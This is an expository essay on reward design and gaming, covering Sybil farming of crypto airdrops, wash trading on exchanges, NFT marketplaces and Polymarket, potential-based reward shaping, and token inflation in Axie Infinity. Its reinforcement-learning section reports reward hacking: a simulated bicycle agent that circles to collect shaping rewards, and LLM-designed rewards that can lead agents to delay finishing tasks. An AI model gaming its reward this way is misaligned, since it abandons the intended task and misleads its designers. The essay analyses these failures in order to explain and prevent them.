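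The same holds when a blockchain divides a fixed pot among the computers that maintain it. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) shows that if shares are proportional to contributions, participants gain nothing by splitting into several identities or merging into one. They can gain by merging if shares are proportional to the squares of contributions, and by splitting if shares are proportional to the square roots. According to *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022), the proportional rule is the only one that prevents both kinds of gain, pays out the whole pot, treats equal contributors equally and never pays a negative amount.

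Charging for each identity makes splitting less profitable, but large players can still get around the square-root rule. If each address costs $1, the best plan for someone with 10,000 purchases is to use 2,500 addresses with four purchases each. Each address earns $2, which leaves $2,500 after costs. Someone with 20,000 purchases would clear $5,000. In general, for *a* purchases and a cost of *c* dollars per address, the best number of addresses is *a*/(4*c*²) and the net return is *a*/(4*c*), which is proportional to *a*. Cardtable chose the square root to give large players less than their proportional share, but it now does so only for those who honestly use one address. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves a general version of this for voting rules meant to limit the power of large token holders. Even after paying setup costs and fees for each address, a holder who splits optimally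 gets voting power roughly in proportion to tokens held.

A linear rule, which pays everyone the same rate per unit of activity, is therefore the natural defence, but someone with a thousand times the activity receives a thousand times as much. Where activity takes money, this favours the rich. A designer who wants to favour small users has to pay large ones a lower rate, and a large user can then recover the difference by posing as many small ones. A linear rule also doesn't stop anyone from faking activity.

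*FairWave* (2026) proposes a way to choose which computers add entries to a blockchain, and accepts that it favours large participants. Part of a participant's weight in the selection depends on its stake (the tokens it has committed) raised to the power 1.5. Splitting the stake equally among four identities halves this part of the weight. However, a participant with a tenth of another's stake gets only about 3% as much weight from this part.

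In the model by Yaish and Livshits, which Messias and colleagues summarize, an issuer that pays each recipient a fixed amount faces unlimited costs. Dividing a fixed total equally among recipients limits the cost, but honest users then bear the loss. If 1,000 players with one address each are about to share a pot and Dan joins with 1,000 addresses, he takes half of it.

### Arbitrum's tiers

Arbitrum was generous to small users. Each qualifying address could claim between 625 and 10,250 tokens, and the median recipient got 1,250. A hundred addresses at the minimum would have collected 62,500 tokens, about six times the maximum for one address. Fortune (2023) reported that the full supply of 10 billion tokens was worth more than $14 billion on launch day, or about $1.40 each. At that price, the hundred addresses' tokens would have been worth about $87,500.

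The tiers penalised splitting points among addresses, but points rose far more slowly than activity. For activity before the August 2022 upgrade, three points earned 1,250 tokens and 12 points earned 10,250, according to the Arbitrum Foundation. Four addresses with three points each would have got 5,000 tokens, less than half of what one address with 12 points got. But an address earned one point each for passing four, ten, 25 and 100 transactions, and none beyond that. Its first $10,000 in transaction value earned one point, and raising the total to $250,000 earned only two more.

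A farmer who arrived after the upgrade, when points were worth half as much, could get an address to the minimum by moving funds onto the network and making five transactions over two calendar months. Arbitrum deducted a point if all of an address's transactions fell within 48 hours, and another if the address held almost nothing and had used no more than one program on the network. The farmer could avoid both deductions by spacing out the transactions and using two programs. The table compares 500 transactions through one address with the same number through 100 addresses, leaving out points for the value of the transactions. It assumes that each transaction costs 20 cents and each transfer onto the network costs $5.

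| | One address | 100 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions per address | 500 | 5 |
| Points per address | 6 | 3 |
| Total tokens | 1,625 | 62,500 |
| Value at $1.40 | $2,275 | $87,500 |
| Assumed cost | $105 | $600 |

These returns depend on nobody recognizing that the addresses belong to one participant. Nansen says the organizers excluded about 135,000 addresses as likely Sybils. But with a reward of $875 and a cost of $6 per address, farming would have been profitable on average unless the organizers caught more than 99% of the addresses. Farmers could not have calculated this at the time because they knew neither the rule nor the token's price.

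Arbitrum's cap spread the tokens over many addresses. No address received more than about 0.001% of its airdrop, whereas one address received 11.66% of the tokens at 1inch. Messias and colleagues suspect that the 1inch address belongs to a farming operation, partly because it took part in at least 12 other airdrops. A farmer of that size would have needed many addresses at Arbitrum and would be much harder to see in the figures.

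### Twenty thousand accounts and a fake exchange

In July 2023, many people expected ZKsync Era to hold its first airdrop. Between 23 and 31 July, somebody used more than 20,000 accounts to stage an airdrop of a worthless token called Gemstone. Messias and colleagues reconstructed the case from the ledger and conclude that the purpose was to qualify the accounts for ZKsync's own airdrop. They cite press reports of 21,877 accounts.

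The operator also set up an exchange on the network and kept its code private. The accounts received Gemstone and sent it to this exchange, so each had a record of receiving and trading a token. Since the operator was on both sides of every trade, it paid only the network's fees. About 95% of the distributed tokens passed through the operator's fake exchanges, and nearly all of them ended up at a single address.

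That last step makes common control much harder to doubt than in most suspected farms. Messias and colleagues give no figure for what the operator eventually earned, so the case is good evidence of how many identities one participant can create, but not of how much profit they bring.

### What farmers stood to earn

Luo and colleagues come closer to measuring profit with the farms that users reported to Hop. These 150 groups contained 3,551 addresses, or about 24 each. Luo and colleagues collected the addresses' transfers on five blockchains and calculated the reward that each address would have received under Hop's published formula:

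reward = 330.49 tokens × *e* × *v* × $0.1321

The last figure is the token's launch price. The multiplier *e* falls from 2 for the addresses that used Hop earliest to 1 for the latest, and *v* is 1, 2 or 3 for transfers totalling at least $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000. An address that first used Hop at the last moment and moved $1,000 would have earned about $44. The researchers then subtracted network fees and any losses in each transfer, valuing both at that day's prices.

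Hop's formula caps *v* at 3, so a participant who moves more than $3,000 gains by splitting the volume across addresses. One reported address moved $85,397 and earned the same multiplier as if it had moved $3,000. Its owner could have used the same volume to qualify 28 addresses for the top multiplier.

Of the 150 groups, 104 would have made money if Hop had not disqualified them. Most would have made less than $10,000, though a few would have received more than $40,000 in rewards. In most groups the average reward per address was below $200. These sums are modest, and they assume that farmers could have sold all their tokens at the launch price.

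Luo and colleagues state that the multiplier *e* ranges from 1 to 2, but nine of the ten highest rewards they list use a larger value, up to 2.6. The top reward is $341 on their figures and would be $262 with a multiplier of 2. If the stated range is correct and they used the same multipliers to estimate profits, they may have counted too many groups as profitable.

The study also models an amnesty, in which farmers may confess and keep a share π of their reward. A farmer who stays silent keeps everything unless the organizer catches him. If he thinks the chance of being caught is *p*, he should confess when *p* ≥ 1 − π. LayerZero, whose software passes messages between blockchains, offered 15% in 2024, so by this reasoning only farmers who saw at least an 85% chance of being caught should have accepted. In the model, each confession makes the remaining farmers easier to catch, which can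 lead to more confessions. The organizer also pays bounty hunters to find those who stay silent, and offers a choice of contracts so that each hunter picks a task suited to their ability.

Luo and colleagues derive a formula for the best π, but oddly, the share it gives farmers shrinks as the organizer places more value on catching them, although a larger share is what persuades them to confess. The rule for when to confess is more convincing, but it applies only to farmers who have already paid their costs. It doesn't account for the possibility that people who expect an amnesty will open more addresses. In the Arbitrum example, a farmer who confessed would keep about $131 (15% of $875) from an address that cost $6.

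### One identity per person

Proof of personhood is meant to avoid the conflict between generosity and Sybil resistance. A service checks that an applicant is a human who has not registered before, then issues one credential. If Cardtable paid $50 per credential instead of per address, Ruth and Dan would each get $50.

Friedman and Resnick described an early version of this, which they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and then certifies a pseudonym without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature transfers to the letter. The intermediary knows that the applicant has a pseudonym but not which one it is. Each applicant can have only one pseudonym in each community.

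The difficult part is making sure that nobody registers twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur, who showed why a central authority is necessary, gave no method for preventing double registration, and that in practice somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person. This is slow and expensive, so some services settle for a rough estimate. Gitcoin Passport, for example, scores people on things like linking their social media accounts or holding some ether. Messias and colleagues warn that many airdrops rely on the same few services, so a farmer who has invested once in passing the checks can profit repeatedly. They add that even biometric checks do not guarantee full protection. As evidence they cite a 2023 post about Sybil attacks on Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises. The post is by Trusta, which sells Sybil detection.

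Even a perfect check shows only that a different person registered each time, and those people may hand over their credentials. Suppose Dan offers 39 people $10 each to register with Cardtable and let him collect their rewards. After $1 in fees, he makes $39 on each credential. All 40 credentials belong to different real people, so the check has worked as designed. Friedman and Resnick cite earlier economic models of a similar trade, in which people sell names that have earned a good reputation.

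In the splitting formula, proof of personhood raises *c* from almost nothing to the price at which people will lend their identities. Someone who knows about the $50 reward and can easily collect it will want nearly $50 to lend theirs. Cheap credentials will come from people who haven't heard of the reward, can't collect it themselves, or need $10 today. As with entry fees, differences in wealth between participants work against the designer.

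This is still an improvement. Dan can no longer create identities with a script, and has to recruit, pay and trust other people, as any colluder does. They might collect the $50 before he does, or sell him their credentials and then report them stolen, since a certifier has to be able to cancel stolen credentials. A careful buyer would therefore pay less for a credential, or rent it only for the day of the payout.

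Such deals are probably more likely when the reward is large. If Cardtable paid $5 per person, Dan and each recruit would have $4 to share after fees, and he might well decide that 39 separate negotiations weren't worth the trouble. We can't infer from this reasoning how common such deals are.

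## Paying for activity that participants can manufacture

Under a linear rule, participants can't gain by splitting activity among addresses, but they can still gain by manufacturing it. If Cardtable pays a reward of 3% of the price on every card sale, Dan can collect it repeatedly by selling one card back and forth between two addresses he controls.

### Wash trades, market making and speculation

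*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the CFTC's definition of wash trading, in which a trader creates the appearance of purchases and sales without taking market risk or changing position. The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 prohibits the practice in the US markets it covers.

The second part separates wash trading from speculation, because a speculator who buys a card at $50 hoping to sell it at $60 may have to sell it at $40. Market making is harder to distinguish from wash trading. A market maker offers to buy at $48 and sell at $50, and earns the difference when strangers take both offers. It trades constantly and tries to end the day holding almost nothing, so its record can look a lot like Dan's. But it can lose money between a purchase and the next sale, and its customers get to trade when they want to. Dan takes no risk and serves no customers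 because he trades with himself.

### A loop that pays

Cardtable charges a 2% fee on each sale. Dan sells a $100 card from his first address to his second, pays a $2 fee and collects a $3 reward. He then sells it back on the same terms. The card and the $100 are back where they started, and he is $2 richer. After 500 round trips, he has made $1,000. Because he is paying himself, he can set the price as high as his cash allows. At a price of $10,000, he would make $100 per sale.

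In general, participants can exploit a rule if some sequence of actions brings them back to their starting position and pays more than it costs:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ > *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ

Here *r* is the reward for each action and *c* is its cost, including fees and the risk of a penalty. The starting position has to include everything the participant controls. When a card moves between Dan's two addresses, each address's holdings change, but their combined holdings stay the same. The condition also applies to AI agents that pay one another if a single operator owns them all.

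If the reward were 1%, every sale would cost Dan $1 and he would stop, unless he had another motive, such as hoping for an airdrop.

Several cryptocurrency exchanges set their rewards at or above this line in 2018. According to CoinDesk's *FCoin Crypto Exchange Draws Fire for Controversial Business Model*, FCoin planned to issue 51% of its 10 billion tokens to traders, using them to repay trading fees in full. A wash trade therefore broke even, and FCoin also promised to pay out 80% of its fee revenue as dividends. In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), Cong, Li and colleagues report that FCoin's daily volume reached $5.6 billion within a month of launch, more than the rest of the top ten exchanges combined.

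On 8 August, FCoin added a 10% bonus to the repayment. According to an analysis quoted in CryptoSlate's *How some cryptocurrency exchanges incentivize wash trading*, volume rose by nearly 7,000% to over $2 billion, which implies a starting volume of about $30 million. The security firm Hacken found three other exchanges offering repayments of 120% to 130%. One of them, BitForex, conceded in the South China Morning Post's *Cryptocurrency's open secret* that customers could trade with themselves through two accounts.

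Volume jumped in August, as the condition predicts when a break-even loop becomes profitable. But the volume figures came from the exchanges, which could invent trades as well as pay for them. Higher volume also improved their place in public rankings.

Exchanges of this type don't publish traders' identities, so Cong and colleagues used statistical tests. They checked whether the first digits of trade sizes followed a pattern found in many kinds of genuine data, where about 30% of numbers begin with 1. They also checked whether trade sizes clustered at round numbers, as people's choices tend to, and whether very large trades were as rare as on regulated exchanges. The published version of *Crypto Wash Trading* estimates that wash trades averaged more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. Such tests can suggest that a total is inflated, but they can't show who inflated it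 or whether a reward was the reason.

### Sharing a fixed pool

A designer can limit the cost by dividing a fixed reward pool among traders in proportion to their volume. Each extra trade then reduces the reward per dollar traded for everyone, which removes the unlimited profit in Dan's loop but doesn't eliminate the empty trades.

Let the pool be worth *R*, let the fee be a fraction *f* of each trade, and suppose *n* traders care only about the reward. If trader *i* produces volume *v*ᵢ and the total is *V*, the trader's profit is

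*R v*ᵢ/*V* − *f v*ᵢ

An extra dollar of volume increases trader *i*'s reward by *R*(*V* − *v*ᵢ)/*V*² and costs *f*. The trader keeps adding volume until the two are equal. If all traders are alike, each produces *V*/*n*, so *R*(*n* − 1)/(*nV*) = *f*, and therefore

*V* = *R*(*n* − 1)/(*nf*)

The table applies this formula to a pool of $1 million and a 2% fee.

| Traders | Total volume | Total fees | Profit per trader |
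|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $45 million | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 50 | $49 million | $980,000 | $400 |
| 100 | $49.5 million | $990,000 | $100 |

As more traders join, the volume approaches *R*/*f*, or $50 million, though none of the traders wanted what they bought. If they all halved their volume, they would be better off, because their shares of the pool would stay the same and their fees would fall by half. But any one of them could then gain by trading more.

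Honest trade displaces some wash trading. If honest users trade *H* dollars, the first dollar of wash trading earns *R*/*H*, which exceeds the fee only when *H* is below *R*/*f*. With $10 million of honest trade and many wash traders, total volume still approaches $50 million, 80% of it fake. With $60 million of honest trade, wash trading for the reward loses money. The designer can therefore prevent it by keeping *R* below *fH*, but then the reward refunds only part of the fees honest users pay.

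The table also suggests why a marketplace might tolerate the practice. With 100 traders, it gives away $1 million in tokens it created and collects $990,000 in fees, in effect selling the tokens to wash traders. Hacken compares the schemes at FCoin and similar exchanges to a public token sale without the usual marketing and legal costs.

### LooksRare and X2Y2

Each day, the NFT marketplace LooksRare divided a set number of its tokens among users in proportion to their trading volume, according to *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022). That study covers Ethereum up to 18 January 2022. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) dates LooksRare's launch to 10 January and finds that NFT wash trading peaked the next day.

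La Morgia and colleagues traced the sales of each NFT and looked for groups of accounts in which it could pass from any member to any other. They removed exchanges and programs, as well as groups in which nobody had paid anything, because these can create loops for innocent reasons. Then they looked for evidence that the accounts in a group were under common control. In some groups, the accounts had broken even on the trades, apart from network fees. In others, one account had funded the traders beforehand or collected their money afterwards. The study also counted any account that sold an NFT to itself.

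By this method, wash trades made up 84.79% of LooksRare's volume, or $3.3 billion. They made up 0.49% of the volume on OpenSea, a larger marketplace that paid no such reward. A third marketplace, Rarible, used the same proportional rule as LooksRare, but wash trades were only 2.62% of its volume, so a reward for volume doesn't always attract wash trading on LooksRare's scale.

In one case, two accounts sold the same NFT eight times in less than an hour. The highest price was 930 ether (Ethereum's currency), but the sales added up to 5,734 ether. LooksRare charged them 114.65 ether, about 2% of that total, and they collected tokens worth about $1.49 million. After all fees, they made about $1.1 million.

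These traders earned rewards worth nearly four times the fees they paid LooksRare. In the model with ten equal traders, rewards exceed fees by only 11%. The traders were early, when competition had probably not yet driven volume up to the predicted level.

La Morgia and colleagues calculated profits for 457 wash-trading operations at LooksRare and found that 365 had made money, about $417 million in total. That total may be too high. They credited each operation with the first reward its accounts claimed afterwards, so the same tokens could be counted several times if an account traded several NFTs before making one claim. At Rarible, the estimated gains of $3.3 million exceed the $1.2 million of wash volume that supposedly earned them, which makes it more likely that the estimates contain such errors.

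Even so, wash traders profited more reliably from the reward than from the traditional method of fooling a buyer into overpaying. La Morgia and colleagues found 4,126 NFTs that wash traders had resold on marketplaces without such rewards. Almost half of these operations lost money after fees.

Later studies with longer records agree about LooksRare and find similar results for X2Y2, another marketplace that rewarded trading. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024) uses loops in the sales network together with signs of unusual behaviour, and attributes 94.5% of LooksRare's volume and 84.2% of X2Y2's to wash trades. *NFT Bubbles* (2023) uses the analyst Hildobby's method instead and gets 98% and 85%, compared with about 2% for OpenSea.

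*NFT Bubbles* classified only 21% of individual trades on X2Y2 as wash trades, but these averaged about $27,400 each, compared with about $1,300 for the others. Wash traders have good reason to choose high prices, because a higher price increases the reward but not the network's fee for processing the trade.

X2Y2 charged a 0.5% fee. In the model, a given pool attracts four times as much empty volume at that rate as at 2%. Raising the fee or shrinking the pool should reduce empty volume without eliminating it, and LooksRare's experience fits this. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* reports that wash volume fell when LooksRare cut its rewards. According to *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022), many traders kept exploiting the system after LooksRare raised its fees and limited the daily reward.

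### Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. It charged no trading fees and didn't verify identities, and users had reason to hope for an airdrop of free tokens, which the company confirmed in October 2025. When trading between your own accounts costs almost nothing, even a slight chance of a reward can make it worthwhile.

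Sirolly and colleagues examined every trade from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. In a market on the 2024 presidential margin of victory in Pennsylvania, two accounts passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. Then an outsider betting the other way appears to have accidentally filled one account's buy order, leaving both accounts with 7,291 shares.

An older method, from *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021), looks for sets of trades that leave every trader's position unchanged. That pattern breaks if an order is intercepted or if a chain of trades begins or ends with an outsider. Sirolly and colleagues instead check whether accounts that habitually close their positions trade mainly with each other.

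Each account starts with a score equal to the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. The method then replaces each account's score with the average of its starting score and the volume-weighted mean score of its trading partners. It repeats this step until the scores settle.

Suppose a market maker always closes its positions and trades only with people who buy and hold, and those people trade with nobody else. The market maker's score starts at 1 and settles at two thirds, while the buyers' scores start at 0 and settle at one third. Two colluding accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other start with scores of 1 and stay there. Sirolly and colleagues flag a trade when both accounts score above a cut-off, which they set separately for each market between 0.8 and 0.99.

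The method flags 24.2% of all shares traded. The weekly figure reached nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose back to about 20% in early October. These percentages count shares rather than dollars. One group of 43,011 accounts traded 188 million shares worth about $1 million in total, or roughly half a cent each.

There is no list of confirmed wash trades to check these estimates against, but direct payments between accounts provide a partial test. Sirolly and colleagues found 1,028 accounts linked by such payments that had traded 792 million shares and lost only $511 in total. The method flagged 99.9% of the trades within this network. It flagged none of the trades within another suspicious group of 1,816 accounts, whose central account always kept a few thousand shares and so never fully closed its position. The estimate may therefore miss wash traders who take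 simple precautions. It could also wrongly include some professional traders who deal mostly with one another.

There is strong evidence that much of this trading was artificial, but the motive is less certain. Traders may have expected an airdrop, or they may have wanted to push a market up Polymarket's home page, which ranks markets by recent volume.

Sirolly and colleagues recommend judging such exchanges by open interest, the value of shares outstanding in markets that have not yet settled. Because volume counts every trade, a trader can add to it a thousand times with the same $100, but can add to open interest only by leaving money tied up.

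### The bicycle that went in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem in the 1990s. They train a program, called an agent, that tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping.

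In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

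Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that repeats them often enough scores higher than one that goes to the goal. Dan's loop works the same way, with the 2% fee in place of the 1-point deduction.

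The repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which estimates how good it is to be there. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an additional reward of

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Over three steps, the additional rewards add up to

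[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). Without discounting, a loop therefore earns zero from the potentials. In Klassen's example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the agent gains 3 points for moving forward and loses 3 for moving back, so it ends the loop 2 points down.

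If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the term for the latest state shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer must set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. In both cases the added rewards sum to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent began. This changes the total reward of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so the best policies remain the best.

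This holds even if the potential is a terrible estimate, although learning may then take longer. Ng and colleagues also prove that a designer who knows nothing more about the task can't rely on any other kind of additional reward, because for some tasks it will make a worse policy look best.

Many current systems lack this protection. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), the theorem doesn't cover Text2Reward and Eureka, which use language models to design rewards. Bonuses given at every step can also favour agents that put off finishing the task, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026).

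### Several agents

With several agents, there may be no single best policy, because the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Researchers usually look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based rewards leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive them. The proof applies the telescoping sum to one agent at a time. Whatever the agents do, the shaping changes agent *i*'s total by the potential of the starting state.

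Potential-based rewards can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a game in which two agents could take a safe option worth 9 points or try to coordinate, gaining 10 points if they then chose the same action and losing 10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate 72% of the time. They always coordinated when the potential favoured coordination, but settled for the safe 9 points when it favoured mismatched choices. They didn't learn to mismatch, because that was not an equilibrium.

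In another version, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents simple bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 points for a mismatch. That bonus outweighed the 10-point penalty, and the agents learned to mismatch.

### What shaping cannot repair

Cardtable could copy the potential-based design by paying an address $3 when a card arrives and charging it $3 when a card leaves. Dan would then earn nothing by selling to himself and would still pay the fee. But the theorem assumes that the designer can always impose the negative part. Cardtable can't collect $3 from an address that Dan has emptied and abandoned, so it would have to hold a deposit from every player.

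The theorem also assumes a fixed number of agents, but Dan can add addresses whenever he likes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that paying a bonus only once keeps an agent from accumulating it repeatedly. At Cardtable, Dan could still collect a one-time welcome bonus repeatedly, because opening a new address returns him to the starting state.

A more basic difference is the purpose of the payment. Shaping is meant to help an agent find behaviour that the underlying reward already favours. Cardtable wants to attract people who would not otherwise play, so it has to change which behaviour pays best, and a reward that satisfied the theorem exactly could not do that. Its designers need the weaker condition that no loop pays more than it costs. That condition would stop Dan's endless sales, but it would not ensure that the reward went to people who stay.

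For the same reason, shaping can't correct a wrong underlying reward. If an AI team's basic reward is 3% of trading volume and each trade costs 2%, trading in circles is already the best policy. Adding a shaping potential based on loyalty, enjoyment or anything else the team values may change how quickly an agent discovers circular trading, but it will remain the best policy.

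## Rewards that lose value as more people earn them

A token is worth only what somebody will pay for it, so a game that pays players in its own token can hand out more tokens every month while its players earn less money. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles didn't have this problem, because a point is worth the same to a learning program however many points other programs collect.

### A token with one use

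Cardtable pays five tokens for every match won. Suppose the average player wins 20 matches a month, earning 100 tokens. The only use for tokens is making starter decks, which newcomers need in order to play. Existing players destroy 400 tokens to make each deck.

Let *N* be the number of players at the start of a month and *A* the number of newcomers. Each player earns *m* tokens, and each new deck uses up *k*. If the stock of tokens is *S* at the start of the month, at the end it is

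*S* + *mN* − *kA*

The price also depends on demand. Since tokens are useful only for supplying newcomers, assume that people together want to hold $100 worth of tokens for each of that month's newcomers. The price is then $100 × *A* divided by the stock at the end of the month. In the table, the stock starts at 6 million, newcomers begin earning the month after they join, and nobody leaves.

| Month | Players | Newcomers | Tokens created | Tokens destroyed | Stock at end | Price |
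|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 million | 1.6 million | 5.2 million | 7.7 cents |
| 2 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | 15.0 cents |
| 3 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 1.8 million | 2.4 million | 3.4 million | 17.6 cents |
| 4 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 3.4 million | 17.6 cents |
| 5 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 3.0 million | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | 15.0 cents |
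| 6 | 36,000 | 2,250 | 3.6 million | 0.9 million | 6.7 million | 3.4 cents |
| 7 | 38,250 | 0 | 3.8 million | 0 | 10.5 million | 0 |

At first the game grows by half each month, and deck-making destroys twice as many tokens as the players create. From month 3 to month 5 newcomers keep arriving at the same rate, but by month 5 there are so many players that they create more tokens than the new decks use up. When arrivals drop in month 6, the price falls by 78%. In month 7 nobody joins, and although nobody has cheated, the tokens are worthless unless buyers expect a revival.

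The stock stays level only when *kA* = *mN*, so the number of newcomers each month must equal *m*/*k*, or 25%, of the existing players. At that rate, the 24,000 players of month 4 would have to grow to almost 16 billion within five years.

Players also reduce the value of one another's earnings. If one player in month 5 wins twice as many matches, she earns twice as much, because 100 extra tokens barely affect the price when the stock is 4 million. If everybody does the same, the stock ends the month at 7 million and the price falls to 8.6 cents. Each player then plays twice as much but earns only $17.14 instead of $15.00.

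Durable decks make the problem worse because if players who quit sell their decks, newcomers can buy those instead of new ones. A game that gained and lost 6,000 players a month would need no new decks, while its players kept creating tokens.

### Axie Infinity's boom

Axie Infinity, made by the Vietnamese studio Sky Mavis, had an economy much like this one. Players fight with teams of three digital pets called Axies, each an NFT. Stone, Doucet and colleagues explained in *Axie Infinity*, an analysis from November 2021, that players earned a token called Smooth Love Potion (SLP) for completing daily tasks, beating computer-controlled opponents and winning battles against other players. Within the game, players could use SLP only to breed Axies, which destroyed the tokens spent. Breeding also cost some of a second token, AXS, which was meant to give its holders a say in running the game.

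Newcomers needed a team of three Axies, which many borrowed in return for a share of their earnings. The price of the cheapest Axie peaked at $340.76 in August 2021, when a team cost more than $1,000. People paid this because the game paid well. Until that August, an account could earn 150 SLP a day from daily tasks and computer opponents, plus rewards for beating other players. SLP's price peaked between 30 and 35 cents, and at 30 cents, 150 SLP was worth $45. Stone and colleagues put the average daily wage in the Philippines, where about 55% of players lived, at $41.49.

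Sky Mavis said daily players rose from 38,000 in April 2021 to over 2 million in October. Lai, Fan and Cai, in *Quantitative Analysis of Play-to-Earn Blockchain Games*, found a peak of 1,348,600 active addresses a day, in early November. They counted addresses that made transactions on the game's blockchain, where players could claim SLP only once every 15 days, so someone who battled daily might appear in their data just twice a month. Sky Mavis counted accounts that battled, so its figure is probably the better guide to how many accounts were earning SLP, though neither figure is a count of people.

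From June to August 2021, breeding destroyed about as much SLP as players created. By November, according to Stone and colleagues, players were creating 100 to 200 million SLP a day while breeders were destroying 50 to 100 million. The price had fallen to between 5 and 10 cents.

Sky Mavis had already tried to close the gap. On 10 August it halved the rewards for daily tasks and for battles against computer opponents, and raised them for battles between players. In September it raised the SLP cost of breeding by an average of 66%. Stone and colleagues thought the higher cost didn't address the problem, which was that players had too little need for new Axies. Axies never died, and by the end of October there were 8.4 million of them.

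### Four created for every one destroyed

In early February 2022, Sky Mavis admitted that players were creating about four times as much SLP each day as breeding destroyed. It said the economy needed "drastic and decisive action now" or would risk "total and permanent economic collapse", according to SPIN.ph's *SLP earnings in Axie Infinity will 'sunset' to zero in adventure mode* (2022).

The studio stopped paying SLP for daily tasks and for beating the computer. YugaTech's *Axie Infinity Season 20 to bring economic balancing adjustments* reports that this would remove about 45 million SLP a day from daily tasks and 130 million from beating the computer. Cryptonewz's *AXS and SLP Move Higher as Axie Infinity Reveals Economic Revamp* puts the same rewards at 14% and 40% of all new SLP. The two reports are consistent, since dividing either amount by its percentage gives a total of about 325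 million SLP a day. Beating the computer had paid each account at most 50 SLP a day, so at least 2.6 million accounts must have been collecting that reward, which supports the studio's high count of players.

If players created 325 million SLP a day and breeders destroyed a quarter of that, or about 80 million, players would still have earned 150 million a day from battles with each other after the cuts. Sky Mavis also reduced most battle rewards by up to a third. Even if it had cut them all by a third, players would have created about 100 million a day, more than breeders destroyed, so the supply would have kept growing unless breeding increased. The studio acknowledged that the cuts alone would not be enough and promised new ways to spend SLP, such as cosmetic items and tournaments with entry fees.

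The cuts reduced what a starting-rank player could earn by winning ten battles a day from 135 SLP to 50, so the price had to rise 2.7 times to keep their income the same. Similarly, if Cardtable had halved its rewards in month 6, the price would have been 4.6 cents instead of 3.4, but each player would have earned $2.30 instead of $3.36. Cutting emissions helps people who hold tokens at the expense of those who earn them, which gives people who play for money a reason to quit.

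SLP rose only briefly after the announcement. Naavik, the games research publisher behind the analysis by Stone and colleagues, found in June 2022 that the number of daily players had peaked in December and then fallen by more than 250,000 a month for four months. Even the best players, if they owned their Axies, could earn only about 44 cents a day, while the cheapest Axie cost $3.33.

Naavik describes a loop in which fewer people joining makes Axies cheaper, so breeding pays less and breeders buy less SLP. SLP's price then falls, players earn less, and even fewer people join. *Exploring the Sustainable Development of Web3 Game Token Economy* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that token prices and active users rose and fell together in Axie Infinity and another game, Alien Worlds. That is consistent with such a loop, but the paper's charts can't separate the effect of prices on users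 from the reverse, and for Axie it used the price of AXS rather than SLP.

The game's decline began before the hack and market crash that made it worse. Players had been leaving since December 2021, and by January even highly skilled players with borrowed Axies were earning less than the Philippine minimum wage. In spring 2022, news broke that North Korean hackers had stolen over half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the link between the game's blockchain and Ethereum, and the whole crypto market crashed in May.

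McGuinness says SLP fell below 1% of its peak price in February 2022. That looks too early, because YugaTech gives a price of about one cent that month, roughly 3% of the peak. Naavik's estimates of players' earnings imply a price of about 0.37 cents in June, close to the 1% mark.

### The end of SLP rewards in Origins

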